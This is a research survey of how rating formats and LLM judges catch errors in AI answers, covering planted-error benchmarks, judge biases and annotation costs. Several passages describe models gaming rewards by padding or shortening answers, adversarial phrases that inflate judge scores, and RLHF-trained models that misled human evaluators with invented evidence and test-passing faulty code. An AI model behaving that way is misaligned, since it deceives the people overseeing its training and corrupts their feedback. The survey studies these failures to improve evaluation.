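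An argument can also mislead even if every sentence in it is true. A history of penicillin might describe Fleming's discovery at length and the later work on the drug so briefly that readers credit him with all of it. The rater could highlight several sentences, but correcting any one of them wouldn't fix the problem, which is their relative emphasis.

CH-Wang and colleagues gave annotators tick boxes for the whole answer as well as marks for passages. Their list of reasons for disliking a passage also included being too one-sided and lacking depth, faults that often extend beyond the highlighted words. MQM's 25-point tag for garbled translations serves a similar purpose, though it doesn't record what went wrong. These options let raters record a general fault, but the studies didn't measure how often raters noticed one.

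A related difficulty with step-by-step reasoning is that one mistake can make all the later steps wrong. *Cliff* (2026) describes a training method in which the judge looks only for the first mistake and treats the steps before it as valid, so the judge doesn't have to decide whether each later step contains a new error or follows from the old one. This works for a chain of reasoning but not for a historical account whose emphasis is misleading throughout.

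### Getting a better score by saying less

A model can avoid errors by making fewer claims. Whether this raises its overall reward depends on how developers combine the rewards for individual sentences. The table compares three invented answers, with +1 for each true sentence and −1 for each false one. The full answer has eight true sentences and two false ones. The short answer keeps only two of the true sentences, and the padded answer adds ten true but irrelevant sentences to the full one.

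| Reward | Full answer | Short answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus one for each error | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Average over sentences | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Sum over sentences | 6 | 2 | 16 |
| Lowest sentence reward | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Three of the four rules favor the short answer, and the fourth, the sum, favors the padded one. None favors the full answer, so developers also have to reward useful content.

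Wu and colleagues showed the effect by removing one reward model at a time. Without the completeness reward, answers became 8% shorter, and the completeness score fell from 0.266 to 0.123. The researchers described these answers as concise and factual but lacking relevant information. Without the relevance reward, answers became 76% longer because the model copied large parts of the Wikipedia passages.

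Shorter answers weren't always more accurate, either. When the researchers raised the weight on relevance from 0.3 to 0.4, answers became 24% shorter, but the share of sentences rated factually correct fell from 81.6% to 76.0%. The model had begun to answer more directly and use less supporting material from the passages.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports padding in a newer system that checks individual claims. In one version without a relevance reward, the model raised its factual precision and detail by adding true statements barely related to the question. An LLM judge preferred its answers to the starting model's only 36.9% of the time. Combining factual precision with a relevance reward raised this win rate to 54.4%, while precision remained 23.1 points above the starting model's. When the researchers then gave much more weight to detail, the model made 88% more factual claims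 than the starting model, but the win rate fell to 45.7%.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a factual checklist prepared in advance for each question, a preference reward model to maintain general quality, and a penalty for excessive length. Ordinary preferences can complement claim-level checks because a person comparing two answers may notice that one hardly answers the question.

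The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes research that found that summing step rewards was a main cause of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. Using the lowest future reward instead of the sum substantially reduced the problem. This change removes the benefit of padding, but the table shows that it doesn't discourage very short answers unless something else rewards completeness or a correct result.

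*Cliff* works out when credit for partly correct reasoning could make a wrong solution more attractive than a right one. Let each token in a correct solution earn credit $A$, and let each token before the first mistake in a wrong solution earn a fraction $\lambda$ of that. The method subtracts an amount $b$ from both. With a typical correct solution of length $L_{\text{cor}}$ and a maximum length of $L_{\text{max}}$, the correct solution always earns more in total if

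$$L_{\text{max}}(\lambda A - b) < L_{\text{cor}}(A - b)$$

In an invented example with $A$ = 1 and $b$ = 0.05, a correct solution has 300 tokens and the maximum is 1,000. At $\lambda$ = 0.5, a wrong solution could earn 450 points and the correct one 285. At $\lambda$ = 0.2, the wrong solution could earn at most 150. Correct solutions in the researchers' data were about 0.3 times the maximum length, so any $\lambda$ below 0.3 was enough to keep them ahead of wrong ones.

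A wrong solution could still earn more by delaying its first mistake unless $\lambda A \le b$. The researchers therefore set $\lambda$ to 0 in their main experiments, which gives no positive credit for the steps before the mistake. They don't consider this essential, because a longer correct beginning may contain real progress. The extra steps are a problem only if they are padding or repetition and the judge accepts them as valid.

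People asked to correct an answer may also delete the faulty text instead of fixing it. The bad edits in *HelpSteer3* shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while the good edits lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because deleting text is easier than writing it. An editor who isn't sure when Fleming discovered penicillin can delete the year, which removes the false claim but leaves the reader without the date.

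## Which format catches planted errors

It is hard to measure how many errors each format catches because nobody has a complete list of the mistakes in a typical answer. Researchers therefore plant an error by changing a detail in a correct answer, then check whether the judge's verdict changes. Most of these tests use LLM judges, which can judge thousands of answers in several formats with no memory of earlier ones.

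### Altered copies of correct answers

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) presents a test set called FBI, built from 500 prompts. GPT-4-Turbo answered each prompt and then wrote altered copies of its answers. Students checked the copies by hand. Of the 2,400 copies, 1,884 contain an error from one of 22 categories, such as a wrong date, a wrong formula or an ignored instruction. The other 516 contain harmless edits, such as paraphrases, that should not change the verdict.

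The test used five LLM judges in three formats. In single scoring, the judge scores one answer alone. In pairwise comparison, it sees the original and the altered copy, and either picks the better one or calls them equal. In reference-guided scoring, it scores the altered copy alongside the original, which is labeled as the correct answer. The table gives GPT-4-Turbo's results. The last column shows how often a harmless edit affected its verdict.

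| Format | Missed: facts | Missed: reasoning | Missed: instructions | Missed: long-form writing | Affected by harmless edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score with explanation | 54% | 25% | 57% | 57% | 29% |
| Single score with rubric | 73% | 33% | 80% | 85% | 4% |
| Comparison with explanation | 46% | 35% | 67% | 77% | 26% |
| Comparison on one named quality, with rules | 42% | 32% | 61% | 64% | 28% |
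| Score against a reference | 11% | 4% | 49% | 26% | 37% |

On average, judges missed more than half of the errors. GPT-4-Turbo was the best of the five judges when it had no reference answer. Adding a general rubric made its scores steadier but less useful, because they hardly changed in response to either harmless edits or real errors. Widening the rubric's scale from three points to five helped slightly.

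The reference answer helped most because it gave the judge the right date instead of relying on the judge to know it. It would also help when two answers share a wrong date, because the judge scores each one against the reference. But FBI made the task unusually easy. The altered copy matched the reference except where the researchers had changed it, so the judge only had to spot the difference, whereas a real answer would be worded differently throughout.

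### Newer judges and answers about pictures

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with models that can read images. Its test set, FOCUS, has more than 4,000 altered items. Some are written answers about a picture, with changes such as replacing a dalmatian with a labrador or a 15% rise in population with a 12% rise. Others are pictures generated from a written prompt. Reviewers kept the subtle but meaningful errors, rejected the glaring ones and put harmless edits in a separate group.

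These are the results for written answers when the judges had a plain prompt, without a rubric or a list of qualities to assess:

| Judge | Errors missed: single / pairwise / reference | Affected by harmless edits: single / pairwise / reference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% / 13% / 15% | 57% / 85% / 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44% / 16% / 19% | 52% / 82% / 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42% / 23% / 20% | 57% / 87% / 77% |
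| Qwen3.5 | 41% / 14% / 22% | 50% / 86% / 74% |

All four judges missed far fewer errors in pairwise comparisons than in single scoring. With generated pictures, they missed 46% to 55% of errors in single scoring, 32% to 36% in pairwise comparisons and 22% to 30% with a reference. Naming the qualities to assess reduced the misses in pairwise comparisons to between 18% and 26%, and Khan and colleagues recommend this version.

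The right-hand column makes that recommendation less convincing. Averaged over the four judges, real errors affected the pairwise verdict in 84% of cases and harmless edits in 85%. For single scores, the figures were 60% and 54%. A judge that reacts equally often to both is detecting changes rather than errors. Some reactions to harmless edits may be reasonable, since many of these edits probably began as attempts to plant an error and could have made the answer slightly worse. The gap was wider in FBI, where GPT-4-Turbo with a reference reacted to 89% of factual errors and 37% of harmless edits.

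Khan and colleagues also checked whether the references had made the task too easy by generating new ones that were still correct but worded differently. Gemini's miss rate on written answers rose from 15.1% to 18.8%, and Qwen's from 21.8% to 23.1%, so most of the benefit remained. For pictures, the new references lowered the miss rate. Having the judges reason for longer helped with single scores for written answers but generally made pairwise comparisons worse.

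Judges sometimes mention an error in their explanation without lowering the score. In both tests, another LLM checked the explanations for any mention of a mistake. Counting these mentions as catches improved the results only slightly, and in FOCUS the improvement was larger for single scores than for comparisons. Most of the missed errors weren't mentioned in the explanations either, so the judges probably never noticed them.

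### Three ways of counting a miss

In both test sets, the definition of a miss depends on the format, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. The next table applies the three definitions to two useless judges. One picks at random from all the available options. The other gives every answer 8 out of 10 and calls every pair a tie.

| Format | What counts as a miss | Misses by the random judge | Misses by the unvarying judge |
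|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, 1 to 10 | The altered copy gets the same score as the original | 10% | 100% |
| Comparison with a tie option | The judge doesn't pick the original | 67% | 100% |
| Score against a reference, 1 to 10 | The altered copy gets a perfect score | 10% | 0% |

The random judge would look excellent at single scoring, because any change in the score counts as a catch, even a rise. A judge that never gives full marks would look perfect at reference-guided scoring. Llama-3-70B is a real example from FBI. With a reference, it missed only 1% to 5% of errors in each group, the best result of any judge, but it gave a perfect score to only 13% of the harmless edits.

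These definitions make single scoring look easier, because guessing would miss more errors in comparisons. They therefore don't explain why comparisons missed fewer errors than single scoring in FOCUS. In FBI, when GPT-4-Turbo had to explain its verdicts, it missed more errors in comparisons than in single scoring in three of the four groups, and the definitions may explain part of that gap. A fairer measure would count only cases in which the altered copy did worse than the original, and subtract the rate at which harmlessly edited copies did worse.

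### When only the style changes

Tripathi and colleagues tested how often judges change their verdicts when an answer's style changes but its content is meant to stay the same. They recorded which of two chatbot answers each judge preferred, then had a model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions to leave the content unchanged, including any mistakes. Across four open-weight judges from the Llama and Qwen families, 35% of pairwise verdicts flipped to the rewritten answer, compared with 9% of verdicts based on separate scores. The pairwise rate was at least 25% for every judge and style, while the rate for separate scores never exceeded 12%.

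In another test, judges assessed only whether answers followed the formatting instructions in the prompt, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and both answers in each pair followed them all. When judges scored the answers separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs. When they compared the answers directly, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, although ties were allowed.

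Steady scores don't prove that a judge is good at finding errors, as the unvarying judge above shows. Tripathi and colleagues therefore also planted violations of one, two or three formatting instructions. Judges generally ranked the faulty answer lower in both formats. When a model rewrote the faulty answer in an assertive tone, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially for one or two violations, while accuracy based on scores held steady. But it is much easier to check whether a text has three paragraphs than whether a date is right, and this part of the study used only two judges, both from 2024.

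Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that the better format depends on the pair. They used 319 trick pairs and 1,131 human judgments of ordinary chatbot pairs. In each trick pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human verdict. The hybrid column shows their method, PREPAIR.

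| Judge | Trick pairs: scores / comparison / hybrid | Ordinary pairs: scores / comparison / hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.4% / 36.1% / 54.2% | 51.6% / 60.7% / 61.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% / 68.0% / 78.1% | 61.7% / 67.2% / 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% / 77.7% / 80.9% | 54.6% / 67.9% / 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% / 85.9% / 86.2% | 52.3% / 69.4% / 69.5% |

Scores did better on the trick pairs, but their lead shrank from 16 points with the weakest judge to two with the strongest, so it may matter less with current models. Comparisons did better on the ordinary pairs, and their lead stayed large with stronger judges.

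The researchers then read the judge's explanations for 100 trick pairs that it had got wrong in comparisons. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the bad answer and chosen it anyway. That is a much larger share than FBI and FOCUS suggest, probably because the errors were different. A judge can see that an answer doesn't do what the user asked and still choose it for its polish, but it is more likely to overlook a single altered date.

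In the hybrid method, the judge first writes an assessment of each answer without seeing the other. It then reads both assessments and picks a winner. As a control, Jeong and colleagues had judges write assessments in the same layout with both answers in view. Five of the six judges did better on the trick pairs when they wrote the assessments separately, and the sixth, GPT-4o, did equally well either way, so reading each answer alone mattered. The final output is still only a winner. If the judge notes in both assessments that the year is wrong, developers will have a record of the error only if they save the assessments.

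Pairwise comparison can be harder to manipulate than absolute scoring. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, cites a study in which it was more resistant to "universal adversarial phrases", short pieces of text designed to raise the score of almost any answer they are added to.

### Scores that don't move

A judge's score can stay the same after an irrelevant change because the judge ignored the change or because the scale is too coarse to show its reaction. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports cases of coarse scales hiding a reaction in AI judges of speech quality. When the researchers raised the volume of recordings by six decibels and changed nothing else, all five judges that could compare clips favored the louder version, choosing it 54% to 62% of the time (counting a tie as half). One of them, SQ-LLM, gave both versions identical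 scores on its five-point scale but favored the louder one 59% of the time when comparing them. Another, UniSRM, gave 86% of clips the same score after the researchers added a second of silence at each end, but it chose the padded clip only 7% of the time in comparisons.

The scores had made these judges look more impartial than they were. The same effect may explain part of Tripathi and colleagues' 9%, since a small bias towards an assertive tone can disappear when a judge rounds its score.

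Huo and colleagues also asked 15 people to compare some of the clips, to find out which preferences were unjustified. People disliked sad delivery too, so the judges weren't simply wrong to mark it down. But the judges chose a wordier sentence over a shorter one with the same meaning 71% of the time, compared with 55% for people.

Coarse scores hide real differences in quality too. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers, both by scoring each answer from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two directly. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores to 59.8% of pairs, but it called only 3.9% of pairs a tie in direct comparisons. In 3,662 of the pairs with equal scores, the reference labels favored one answer. GPT-5's direct comparisons agreed with the labels on 78.5% of these pairs, rising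 from 66.3% where the labels showed a small gap to 94.1% where they showed a large one. GPT-5 could evidently detect many differences that its scores didn't show. Landesberg took the reference labels from an existing dataset without checking them, so they are a less reliable standard than a planted error.

*PersEvalBench* (2026) shows the trade-off more directly. Each of its 403 pairs contains one answer that uses a user's history appropriately and one that doesn't. On a five-point scale, five judges gave the better answer a higher score in 63.0% of pairs, the same score in 35.9%, and a lower score in only about 1%. In direct comparisons, they chose the better answer 89.0% of the time. If ties were broken at random, scoring would be right about 81% of the time. Comparisons identified more of the faulty answers, but they also favored a faulty answer far more often than scores did.

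An invented example shows how these results fit together. Suppose a wrong year in an answer about penicillin lowers a judge's impression by 0.3 points, and a confident tone raises it by 0.5. If two answers differ only in the year, the correct one wins the comparison by 0.3. If the wrong answer also sounds more confident, it wins by 0.2. A judge scoring in whole points would usually give both answers the same score in either case.

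Comparison therefore picks up small differences of every kind, relevant or not. It beats single scoring in FOCUS, where the planted error is the only difference between the two texts, but loses to it on trick pairs, where the worse answer is more polished. Comparison can also fail on closely matched texts. FBI's pairs were matched in the same way as FOCUS's, and its older judges still missed many errors. Two answers that a model writes independently differ in length, tone and structure as well as accuracy, so results from near-identical copies probably overstate how well comparison catches errors in ordinary use.

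A judge may name a winner even when there is almost no difference between two answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's scores for two sets of answers differed by an average of 0.19 on a ten-point scale, yet it kept picking winners in comparisons and often picked a different one when asked again. Showing each pair in both orders exposes many of these arbitrary choices. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), which tests how well judges rate search results, found that in most failed comparisons the judge changed its choice when the order changed, which the researchers counted as a tie. The judge seldom chose the worse passage both times.

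### A correct answer in every pair

FBI and FOCUS also gave the pairwise judge an unlabeled reference answer, because the pair always contained the correct original. A judge that can't recall when Fleming discovered penicillin can notice that the date is 1928 in one text and 1938 in the other, then look for a reason to trust one of them. If it scores the altered copy alone, it sees only 1938 and has no discrepancy to investigate.

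Neither test had judges assess each text separately while seeing both, as Song and colleagues had translators do. So the results can't show whether comparisons were more sensitive in FOCUS because judges saw both texts together or because they judged one against the other.

Every planted error in these comparisons appeared in only one of the two answers. The same is true of other well-known tests. *JudgeBench* (2024) has 350 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and a judge that calls the pair a tie in both orders gets no credit. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) pairs a correct answer with a subtly flawed one in each of its 2,092 items. A judge could score perfectly on such tests without ever having to say that both answers are wrong. The low miss rates for comparisons in FOCUS therefore don't measure how well comparisons catch errors that both answers share.

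### Planting the same error in both answers

A test of shared errors would start with two correct answers, A and B, that a model has written separately, and a false detail that fits into both. This gives four pairs:

| | B says 1928 | B says 1938 |
|---|---|---|
| **A says 1928** | No error | One-sided error |
| **A says 1938** | One-sided error | Shared error |

Judges would assess all four pairs in every format. The plain comparison cannot record the shared error, so it mainly tests the theory. If the wrong year harms both answers equally, judges should choose A as often in the bottom-right pair as in the top-left one.

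For the other formats, researchers would measure how much the verdict changes between the same two pairs. With scores, they would measure the fall in each answer's average, and with a both-bad option, the rise in the share of "both bad" verdicts. The error-free pair gives the false-alarm rate, which FBI and FOCUS left out when they reported miss rates. Harmless edits to both answers would provide a second baseline.

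The four pairs would also show whether a second answer can hide an error. The faulty version of A appears once beside a correct B and once beside a B with the same mistake. Its own text is identical both times, so any difference in its average score $\bar{s}$ must come from B:

$$M = \bar{s}(A_{1938} \mid B_{1938}) - \bar{s}(A_{1938} \mid B_{1928})$$

Suppose the faulty A scores 3.5 out of 7 beside the correct B and 5.0 beside the faulty B, so that $M$ is 1.5. The judge should also score A alone, to show where the difference comes from. If A scores 4.8 alone, then 1.3 points of the difference arise because the correct B exposes the error, and the other 0.2 because a second answer with the same date makes A look more credible. If A scores 3.7 alone, most of the difference comes from the shared error instead.

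Two additions would help explain the misses. Asking the judge directly when Fleming discovered penicillin would separate errors it could not have recognised from errors it overlooked. A fifth kind of pair, with 1938 in A and 1935 in B, would show whether two wrong answers are easier to catch when they give different dates.

Planted errors also differ from the ones that models make on their own. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), three LLM judges checked single answers for errors that researchers had induced. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were correct, ranged from 79.7% to 87.9%. On average, a judge was no worse than the other two at catching induced errors in its own model's answers. But the models probably would not have made these errors without being induced to, so the result may not hold for errors that the answering model and the judge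 both make consistently, such as giving the same false date. A good test would include such errors, like the self-consistent ones that Tan and colleagues collected. The *Eval-Pair Matrix* results also show that the error-free pairs need careful checking, because an answer without the planted error can contain other mistakes, which a judge would be right to flag.

No published study seems to plant the same error in both answers and compare the formats. *Varying Shades of Wrong* (2024) is the closest test of LLM judges. It had models compare pairs of wrong answers and also grade wrong answers for correctness from 0 to 5. But the two answers in a pair could be wrong in different ways, and the comparison prompt required the judge to prefer one, because the aim was to find the less wrong answer. The closest test with people is Song and colleagues' translation study, which measured how consistently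 translators marked errors that appeared in both translations but couldn't count the errors they missed in both.

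## Errors that raters miss in every format

A rater who doesn't notice that both penicillin answers give the wrong year will leave the mistake out of a comparison, a score, an accuracy rating and a set of marked passages alike. This is the main objection to changing the format. The chance that an error reaches the data is the product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{error reaches the data}) = P(\text{rater notices it}) \times P(\text{format records it} \mid \text{rater notices it})$$

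A new format mostly changes the chance that an error gets recorded once a rater notices it. If both answers contain the same error, a plain comparison doesn't record it even when raters notice it, while span marking might record 95% of the cases they notice. The 95% is invented, as are the detection rates in the table.

| Error in both answers | Raters who notice it | Reaches the data by comparison | Reaches the data by span marking |
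|---|---|---|---|
| Both credit the discovery to Marie Curie | 90% | 0% | 86% |
| Both say 1938, and raters work from memory | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| Both say 1938, and raters have an encyclopedia open | 70% | 0% | 67% |

Switching to span marking raises detection of the glaring error by 86 percentage points, but detection of the subtle one by only four. Giving raters an encyclopedia closes most of that gap, but only if they have somewhere to record what they find. If only one of the two answers had the wrong year, an encyclopedia would also help in a pairwise comparison, because more raters would vote against that answer.

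### What careful annotators overlook

A study of professional translators who regularly mark errors gives a rough idea of how high the detection probability can be. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave translators news translations they had already marked, without saying whose marks they were. The translators deleted about a tenth of the marks and added new ones equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese–English and 41% for English–German.

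On the first reading, the translators had therefore found about 75% of the errors on their own final lists for Chinese–English and about 69% for English–German. The true shares are probably lower, because an error that a translator missed twice is on neither list. Some of the new marks may be mistaken, but the revised marks agreed better with other translators' marks than the original ones did, which suggests that many of the new marks were correct.

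People who mark errors in summaries also find different errors. In *Real-World Summarization*, a 2025 paper on evaluating summaries, two annotators marked 176 and 154 errors in the same set of texts. Their agreement was only 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even when any overlap between two marks counted as a match. At least one of them must have missed errors or marked text that was fine, though these figures don't show which.

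*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that people agree less about minor errors than major ones. In nearly perfect translations several paragraphs long, they often disagree about whether a small imperfection is an error.

### Wrong answers that convince people

Training can make raters even less likely to catch errors if it rewards a model for answers that merely look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two 7-billion-parameter models that are now several generations old.

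One model answered questions about long stories, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers saw the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. The other model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Each task had 250 questions. The evaluators stated how confident they were that the model was right, and earned more for correct judgments.

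RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it made people approve their outputs more often. The table shows the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct.

| Task | Source of the training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Reward model trained on human judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
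| Story questions | Reward model trained on Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These evaluators judged one output at a time as right or wrong, so they could record any error they noticed. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the results either, since they used the full three minutes on the story questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540). The trained model invented more plausible evidence for its wrong answers, and its faulty programs often passed every test the students wrote.

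In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the cause of the increase. They found that the training code had cut the stories so short that about 87% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the stories at all. A model trained this way can learn to sound convincing even though it can't learn to answer correctly.

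They then repeated the training with Arena-based rewards, full stories and a newer Llama model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. They tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. Their critique therefore doesn't overturn the evaluators' miss rates, but it makes the original experiment poor evidence that RLHF with adequate information would raise those rates so much.

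Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that they asked people only whether each output was right, and they suggest testing whether more detailed feedback would make them harder to mislead.

### What raters choose when they don't notice

Raters who miss an error still have to enter something. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds this to the Bradley-Terry formula. For Answer C, the copy of Answer A with the date corrected, the formula becomes

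$$P(C \text{ preferred to } A) = \sigma(b + a\Delta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much better C is on careful reflection. The multiplier $a$ represents attention, and is 0 if the raters' choices don't respond to the difference. The default $b$ is a pull towards one answer for some other reason, such as its position on the screen or a familiar layout. With $a$ = 1 and $b$ = 0, this is the ordinary formula.

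C is three points better than A, so attentive raters choose it 95% of the time. If hardly anyone checks dates and $a$ is 0.1, the share falls to 57%. If raters also lean towards A because it comes first, with $b$ = −0.5, they choose C only 45% of the time and prefer A, which has the wrong year.

A developer who sees only that C got 57% of the votes can explain the result in several ways:

| Possible explanation | Δ | a | b | Votes for C |
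|---|---|---|---|---|
| C is slightly better, and raters see it | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 57% |
| C is much better, but few raters see why | 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 57% |
| The answers are equally good, but C comes first | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 57% |
| C is worse, but its layout is more familiar | −1 | 1 | 1.3 | 57% |

More votes would give a more precise estimate of the sum $b + a\Delta$ but wouldn't separate its parts. Xing proves that if defaults can differ from pair to pair, any set of quality scores can be made to fit any set of vote shares. A larger reward model can't fix this, because the missing information isn't in the votes. Using the Bradley-Terry formula amounts to always choosing the explanation in the top row, so a serious but hidden error is scored as a small difference in quality.

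Low attention increases the number of raters needed even when there is no default. If $a$ is 0.1, a majority vote needs roughly 120 raters to be as reliable as one attentive rater.

Uneven attention can put the wrong answer first. In an example adapted from Xing's, X is the best of three answers, Y is second and Z is worst, and 100 people vote on each pair. X's advantages are hard to see, so it beats both Y and Z by only 60 votes to 40. Z's faults are obvious, so Y beats it 88 to 12. The majority is right about every pair, but Y gets 128 votes in total to X's 120, so a Bradley-Terry fit puts Y first.

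Xing looked for signs of such distortions in 15,001 decisive Arena votes on 32 models. No single set of model scores fitted the votes as well as it would have if chance alone explained the mismatches, although the misfit was small. Xing acknowledges that mixing different prompts and voters could also produce this misfit, so it is weak evidence for the attention theory in particular.

Recording how long raters take might help. In a task that Xing reanalysed, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so their times gave information about the size of the difference that their choices didn't. But a rater who never suspects that the year 1938 is wrong may decide just as quickly as one who sees an obvious difference, and the angle task doesn't test that.

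The theory covers only comparisons, but raters can fall back on defaults in other formats too. They might give their usual score, press "pass" or leave a sentence unmarked.

### Does marking errors make people look harder?

The best reply to the objection is that the format can change what raters notice as well as what they record. Raters who have to mark every error or judge every claim may read more closely than raters who only have to choose the better of two answers.

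No published experiment seems to test this directly with people. Such an experiment would plant errors in answers, randomly assign participants to compare the answers, score them or mark the errors, and then ask everyone which mistakes they had noticed. The final question is needed because people who compare or score answers have no place to list the errors they saw.

Such an experiment would also have to control for the time raters spend. Riley and colleagues' translators found many more errors when they went through the same text again in the same format. If marking takes longer than comparing, it could reveal more errors simply because raters read for longer. A developer would then have to decide whether to use that extra time for marking or for a second look.

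Indirect evidence suggests that raters miss some errors even when they read closely. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers checked the accuracy of one sentence at a time from answers by Google's Gemini models. They could search the web, yet their verdicts matched those of high-quality raters only 75.1% of the time.

Reviewers who had to write out their criticisms also missed many errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors at OpenAI reviewed programs containing planted bugs. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review, but they caught substantially fewer bugs than language models did.

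McAleese and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to short reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. A format that requires a comment on every part of a program might lengthen the reviews. It wouldn't help with an unfamiliar library, for which a developer would need a specialist or a good reference.

### Critiques written by a model

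McAleese and colleagues worked on detecting errors rather than on the rating format. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that quotes parts of an answer and explains what is wrong with each. Most of its training data came from contractors who inserted subtle bugs into model-written programs and described each bug. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, so the bugs were harder to find.

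The team then tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one rater had already called "flawless". Most of these tasks didn't involve code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings to only 6%.

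The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's performance, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had already flagged as suspicious. Some reviewers may also have believed an incorrect critique. Even so, the result suggests that the first rater missed many serious faults altogether, and that a different rating scale would not have recorded them.

The critic's main drawback is false alarms. It invented bugs and complained about trivial points much more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more spurious ones. Contractors who started from the critic's comments and could delete or add to them wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone. The assisted contractors caught about as many bugs as the critic did by itself, with fewer false alarms.

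McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance between missed bugs and false alarms is best for training, and they didn't test whether training a language model on the assisted judgments improves it. They also warn that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own.

### Showing evidence or showing a verdict

Jain and colleagues tested which kind of help makes people more accurate. They built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict with a confidence level. It judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, so most needed no human help. The team therefore concentrated on the 280 where its confidence was lowest and unaided people were more accurate than it was.

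Unaided raters judged these sentences correctly 69.3% of the time. Raters who saw the search results and quotations, but not the fact-checker's reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. This was the only form of help that clearly improved overall accuracy. It raised accuracy where the verdict was right and didn't lower it where the verdict was wrong.

Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict did even better when the fact-checker was right, reaching 86%. But they did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so the gain largely disappeared. Showing raters one argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate" avoided this overreliance but didn't help either.

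With practice, unaided accuracy on all the sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7% in a later round with the same pool of raters. Showing the evidence no longer gave a clear benefit on the hard sentences, and showing everything, including the verdict and confidence, significantly lowered accuracy. Training raters may therefore help at least as much as giving them a tool, and developers who provide a tool should keep testing whether it helps.

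Another option is to have several people rate each sentence. In the first round, a majority vote of about five raters per sentence was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individuals. But a majority vote discards errors that only a minority notices. If each of three raters independently has a 30% chance of noticing the wrong year, at least one will notice it 66% of the time, but two or more will only 22% of the time. Sending an expert every sentence that any rater questions would keep more of the real errors, but also more false alarms.

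Automatic marks can also direct raters' attention to likely errors. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), filling in suspected errors before people began cut the time per marked error from 71 to 31 seconds with no loss of quality. Riley and colleagues found that professional translators marked errors more accurately and slightly faster when they started from automatic marks than when they started from scratch. They judged accuracy against other translators' reviewed marks.

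They also tested whether translators would accept false marks, by marking major errors at random places where no translator had marked anything. The translators left 13% of these marks unchanged for Chinese–English and 25% for English–German. One English–German translator left 79% unchanged. Less expert raters might trust false marks more. *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019), an experiment with 1,337 crowd workers, found that badly chosen highlights could lower accuracy.

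## What each format costs

Marking the errors in two answers usually costs more than choosing between them. Published figures range from 1.5 to 12 times as much, largely because researchers count the work differently.

### Time and pay

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, by Wu and colleagues, concludes that detailed feedback costs no more than preferences. Crowd workers spent about six minutes on a question and earned $1.65, whether they marked errors or compared answers. But the workers comparing answers read four per question and judged all six possible pairs, while those marking errors handled only one. The workers marking errors also rewrote the answer and pointed out the source sentences it should have used.

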